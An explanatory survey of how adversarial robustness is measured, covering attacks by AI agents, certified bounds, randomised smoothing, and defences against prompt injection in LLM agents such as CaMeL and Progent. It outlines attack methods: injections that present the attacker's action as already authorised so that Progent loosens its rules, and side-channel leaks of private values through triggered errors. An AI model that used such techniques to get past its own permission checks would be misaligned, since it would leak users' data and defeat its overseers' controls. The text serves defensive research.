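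An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. The best *AutoAdvExBench* agent broke only about one in five real implementations, so if a defence had a 90% chance of being breakable before that agent attacked it and failed, the chance would still be about 88% afterwards. Before relying on an agent's failures, researchers need to measure how often it beats defences known to be weak, and repeat the measurement when the underlying model changes.

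*Claudini* argues that surviving attacks from AI agents should be the minimum for any credible claim of robustness. This is sensible, but Croce and Hein said much the same about AutoAttack, and designers then found defences that scored well on it for reasons other than robustness. An agent that writes new attacks is harder to overfit to than AutoAttack's four fixed attacks, but overfitting could still happen if everyone used the same agent with the same library. Using several attacking models would help, because those that Jain and colleagues compared found different weaknesses, though running three took three times the budget.

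### The case for independent testers

Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that, because so many defences had failed, it was very difficult to judge a new one without an independent test. Their findings support this, since even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines had sometimes overstated their results. Independent testers have less reason to stop when an attack fails, and they can apply the same effort to every defence, which makes the defences easier to compare.

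Critics are biased too, because they get a better paper if accuracy falls further. They can also make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues did when their code allowed changes that were too large. But a critic's bias does less damage than a designer's, because the designer can check a claimed break by running the critic's examples. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they attacked and offered them the code or the adversarial examples. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the other one didn't reply.

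## What can proofs establish that attacks cannot?

However skilled and independent the testers are, their attacks can only lower the figure for a model's robust accuracy, and a figure that has stopped falling may still be far too high. A certified bound supplies the missing lower limit. It proves that no alteration within a stated limit changes the model's label for a particular picture, so a picture with such a proof and the right label must be robust. For any set of test pictures,

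$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a proof guarantees that a model stays correct under attack on 5,000 of 10,000 test pictures, and the best known attack leaves it correct on 6,500. Its true robust accuracy on all 10,000 is then between 50% and 65%. For the 1,500 pictures in between, nobody has found an adversarial example or ruled one out. Better attacks and better proofs can each settle some of them.

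### How a program proves that no attack works

For an ordinary network, the proof concerns the gap between the right label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels. If the smallest gap that any allowed alteration can produce is above zero, no attack can succeed. Finding the smallest gap exactly is *NP-hard*, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow. Programs called *verifiers* therefore often calculate a number that the gap can't fall below, and if that number is above zero, the picture is safe.

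The simplest such calculation is *interval bound propagation*. It starts with the range of values an attacker could give each number in the picture, then calculates a range for every number in the next layer, and so on up to the output.

Interval calculations often give ranges that are too wide. For example, a toy network might have one input, which an attacker can set anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network makes two copies of the input, *a* and *b*, and answers "high" if *a* − *b* + 0.15 is above zero. The copies are always equal, so the result is always 0.15 and no attack works. But the interval calculation treats *a* and *b* as separate numbers between 0.4 and 0.6. It allows for *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6, which gives −0.05, so it can't prove that the answer is always "high".

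A verifier can fix this by splitting the input range in two. If the input lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the lowest result the calculation allows is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.05. The same holds between 0.5 and 0.6, so the whole range is safe. Real verifiers usually split on whether individual units in the network are on or off. The number of cases can double with each unit, so verifiers often run out of time.

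### How close the two limits are

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both limits for the same networks. They first trained a network with ordinary adversarial training. They then used *certified training*, which includes the interval calculation in the loss, to train a second network that is easier to verify and partly copies the first one's answers. They measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack.

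| Data and ℓ∞ limit | Training | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

With certified training, the upper limit on robust accuracy found by attacks and the lower limit established by proofs are 3.3 percentage points apart at 2/255 and less than one point apart at 8/255. If the proofs are sound, no future attack can lower the accuracy measured under attack by more than these gaps. No other kind of defence offers this assurance.

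The zeros for adversarial training come from only ten pictures, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) checked 500 pictures on a similar network at 2/255. The network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier proved only 1.2% of the 500 pictures safe. Current proofs therefore establish almost nothing about whether the network is robust or weak, and the evidence for its robustness still comes from failed attacks.

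A higher certified accuracy therefore doesn't always mean a more robust network. When Melis and colleagues re-ran De Palma's method in their own set-up at 2/255, its certified accuracy was 59.80% and its accuracy under attack was 69.97%. Their own method scored 65.20% and 68.38%. Their network has the higher certified accuracy, but De Palma's could still be more robust, since its true robust accuracy could be as high as 69.97%. They also acknowledge that further tuning might have improved De Palma's result.

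The two limits must also be measured on the same pictures. De Palma's results for another data set, TinyImageNet, include a network with 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.30% accuracy under attack. That would be impossible on a single set of pictures, but the certified figure covers only the first 500.

Training a model so that its robustness can be proved usually makes it less accurate. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 20 points compared with adversarial training, and accuracy under attack by about five. Melis and colleagues list a highest certified accuracy of 40.39% at that limit, for a specialised type of network, while the RobustBench leader has 73.71% accuracy under attack. That comparison overstates the accuracy lost to certification, because the leader was trained on far more images. Robustness without proofs also lowers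 accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the ten models with the best AutoAttack scores on each data set are 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the median ordinary model.

### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers have to follow the calculation inside a network, which becomes impractical for large ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a tight guarantee for a method that avoids this. It is the majority vote over noisy copies whose random choices Lucas and colleagues fixed in their experiments. It works as follows:

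1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label.
4. From the counts, calculate a probability *p*_A that the winning label almost certainly reaches under noise, and a probability *p*_B that no other label exceeds.
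5. Turn these into a radius *R*, the ℓ2 distance within which the majority label can't change:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so an attacker limited to a change of size *R* could shift 1,000 of them by about 5/255 each.

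The proof works because moving a picture by a distance *d* moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*, and the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose the network labels 90% of the original cloud "cat". Cohen and colleagues worked out which possible classifier would lose the most cat labels after the move. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and even that classifier still labels this share of the new cloud "cat":

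$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

With σ = 0.5, the share of "cat" answers is at least 78% after a move of 0.25, 61% after a move of 0.5 and 50% after a move of 0.64, so "cat" keeps its majority for any move shorter than 0.64. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. Nobody can prove a larger radius without more information about the network, because the flat-boundary classifier fits the same probabilities and changes its answer beyond 0.64.

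Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies of each picture to pick the label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each picture, which allows for up to ten false certificates on average over 10,000 pictures.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all copies get the same label and σ is 0.5, 100 copies support a radius of 0.75 and 100,000 copies support about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics processor of the time.

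A system that only needs a label can use 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds. But if the vote is close, the procedure gives no answer, and this happened on 12% of ImageNet photographs. An attacker can cause this by pushing the vote towards a tie, even inside the certified radius. The guarantee still holds for the majority label, but the system doesn't return that label.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. In 2019, with noise level σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, with ordinary accuracy of 67%. With σ = 1, they certified 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3, but ordinary accuracy was only 44%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% at radius 2 for a newer design. It presents these ℓ2 certificates alongside accuracy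 under ℓ∞ attacks, but the two figures are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, because they measure robustness to different kinds of perturbation.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certified accuracy of 65% is proven only for the pictures tested, and is an estimate for new pictures of the same kind. An operator could compute a certificate for each new picture, but without knowing the correct label, this shows only that the model's label is stable. An attacker may also have altered the picture before it arrived. If the certificate has a radius of 0.64 and the attacker changed the picture by less than that, the original would have received the same label, but after a larger change the picture may have both a wrong label and a valid certificate.

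A proof also covers only the changes specified in it. The attack on the panda moved each of 150,528 numbers by 0.007, an ℓ2 distance of about 2.7, so a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 doesn't cover it. If every number moves by the same amount, that radius allows each one to move by less than half of the smallest step in an image file. The certificate also doesn't cover cropping, which can change the picture much more.

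Sometimes a proof is correct, but its assumptions don't match the system. Böhme gives the example of Nakamoto's consensus protocol, for which researchers proved certain safety properties. The proof didn't stop malicious participants from breaking the rules and voting twice, or attackers from splitting the network.

Randomised smoothing also has assumptions that code can break. The proof requires noise that is independent of the picture. If a program reused the same noise, an attacker could search for a picture on which that noise happens to fail. The program would still print radii, but they would be wrong.

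An attack can show that a robustness certificate is wrong by finding an adversarial example inside the certified radius. The proof, an assumption or the code is then at fault, or the certificate is one of the few false ones that the method allows. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports such a check on models that predict a number instead of a label. The smallest harmful changes that its attack found were on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius, and mostly between two and five times as large.

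This result is reassuring but a weak check on the code. If a bug doubled every radius, most would still be smaller than the changes the attack found, so the test would probably miss the bug. We also can't tell from the gap between the radii and those changes whether the proof is too conservative or the attack too weak.

### Restricting what a language model can do

Certificates like these need a limit on how far the input can change, and jailbreaks and prompt injections have none. Some designers have therefore stopped trying to make the model resist hostile text and instead put ordinary code between the model and its tools to control which actions are allowed.

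Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. Its ten designers include Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the defences described above. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the client named in some meeting notes. CaMeL works roughly like this:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a plan as a short program: open the notes, find the client's address, fetch the report, send it.
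2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address.
3. A program carries out the plan and labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the program checks the labels against a policy, for example that the report may go only to people who already have access to it.

Text planted in the notes can't add a step, because the plan already exists. It can still supply a false address, which the check in step 4 is meant to catch. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a simple list of permitted tools isn't enough, because if the assistant may send email at all, an injection can leak data in a plausible message.

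Repeating an attack doesn't help it get past a fixed rule. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, contrast this with Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding assistant, where injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

CaMeL's guarantee holds only within its threat model. Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection within that threat model succeeded on AgentDojo, and that the assistant completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The assistant also used nearly three times as much text with CaMeL.

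The guarantee covers only actions, so a planted document can still produce a misleading summary. Debenedetti and colleagues also showed two ways to leak information indirectly. In one, the attacker triggers an error that may or may not stop the program, depending on a private value, and learns something about that value by seeing whether a later step happened. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that strong guarantees are difficult because the plans are written in a restricted form of Python that still has flexible features, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

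Some useful tasks don't fit CaMeL's design. If a user asks an assistant to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to the calendar, the untrusted text has to cause an action. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but people who approve many requests stop reading them. CaMeL's trust labels are also wrong from the start if an attacker persuades the user to paste in hostile text.

### An early adaptive test

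Most published results for these designs come from fixed lists of injections, and Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their re-test. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported an adaptive test of one of the designs, Progent. Injections generated by *AutoDojo* had also failed to beat it.

Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools and inputs the task needs. Program code applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the assistant reads new material. Narisetty and colleagues tried to get the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's action, using injections that described it as a harmless step someone had already authorised. The assistant ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The table shows attack success rates for three simulated workplaces, averaged over three runs.

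| Workplace | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but its result against the adaptive attack is weak evidence of how well it would withstand a good attacker. On Slack, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording also made the assistant less likely to obey. An attacker who used the better of the two attacks in each workplace would have an average success rate of 4.8%. The office tasks don't test Progent at all, because the small model ignored the injections even without a defence.

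The test used only eight user tasks per workplace. Repeating it three times shows that the results are stable, but doesn't show that they would hold on other tasks. Narisetty and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The results haven't been peer reviewed, and the company behind them builds security tools of this type. The researchers ran no optimised attack and no attack that used only actions Progent already permits, and they name both as the next step. With Progent, the assistant completed 27.1% of its tasks under the standard attack, compared with 45.2% without the defence, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

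### Can anyone prove that guardrails must fail?

Certificates show that some attacks can't succeed, while other proofs aim to show that some defences can't work. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed these impossibility theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some don't apply widely because they are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions.

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A peer-reviewed magazine, *IEEE Security & Privacy*, had published it in May. In an earlier version, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. He models a guardrail as a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof. The argument adapts a version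 of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider statements of the form "no program of *n* bits or fewer prints the prompt *x*", where *x* is a prompt that the policy forbids. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many short programs, so infinitely many of these statements are true.
2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one of these statements, and then prints that prompt.
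3. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 bits when *n* is a million. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the program ever printed a prompt, a short program would have printed something that the checker had just proved no short program can print. So the checker never accepts any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

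This shows that the checker can't prove certain true statements about forbidden prompts. But those statements concern how short a program could print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how short that program could be. The search in step 2 also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts. Vassilev's 2025 argument therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that some harmful prompt will get past any policy. A filter that refuses everything is a counterexample, so a valid theorem would at least have to require that the filter let ordinary requests through.

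Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a large enough table could in principle label each one correctly. But a limit of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 allows about 10^5,000,000 prompts, and Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all.

A simpler argument supports the narrower conclusion that a filter that sees only the words of a request must either refuse some honest users or help some malicious ones. In one of Vassilev's examples, a historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use, and the filter must treat all three alike. The argument assumes that the filter knows nothing about the user and that the harm depends on who is asking, so it doesn't apply to requests that nobody should have answered.

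Neither argument rules out every defence. Vassilev limits his claim to systems that contain information they must protect, so it doesn't cover a model that never learned the information. An assistant with no tool for sending money can't send any, whatever the prompt. Vassilev's proof also doesn't give attackers a method for finding a prompt that works. NIST's advice is sensible whether or not the theorem holds. It recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, with the aim of making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.
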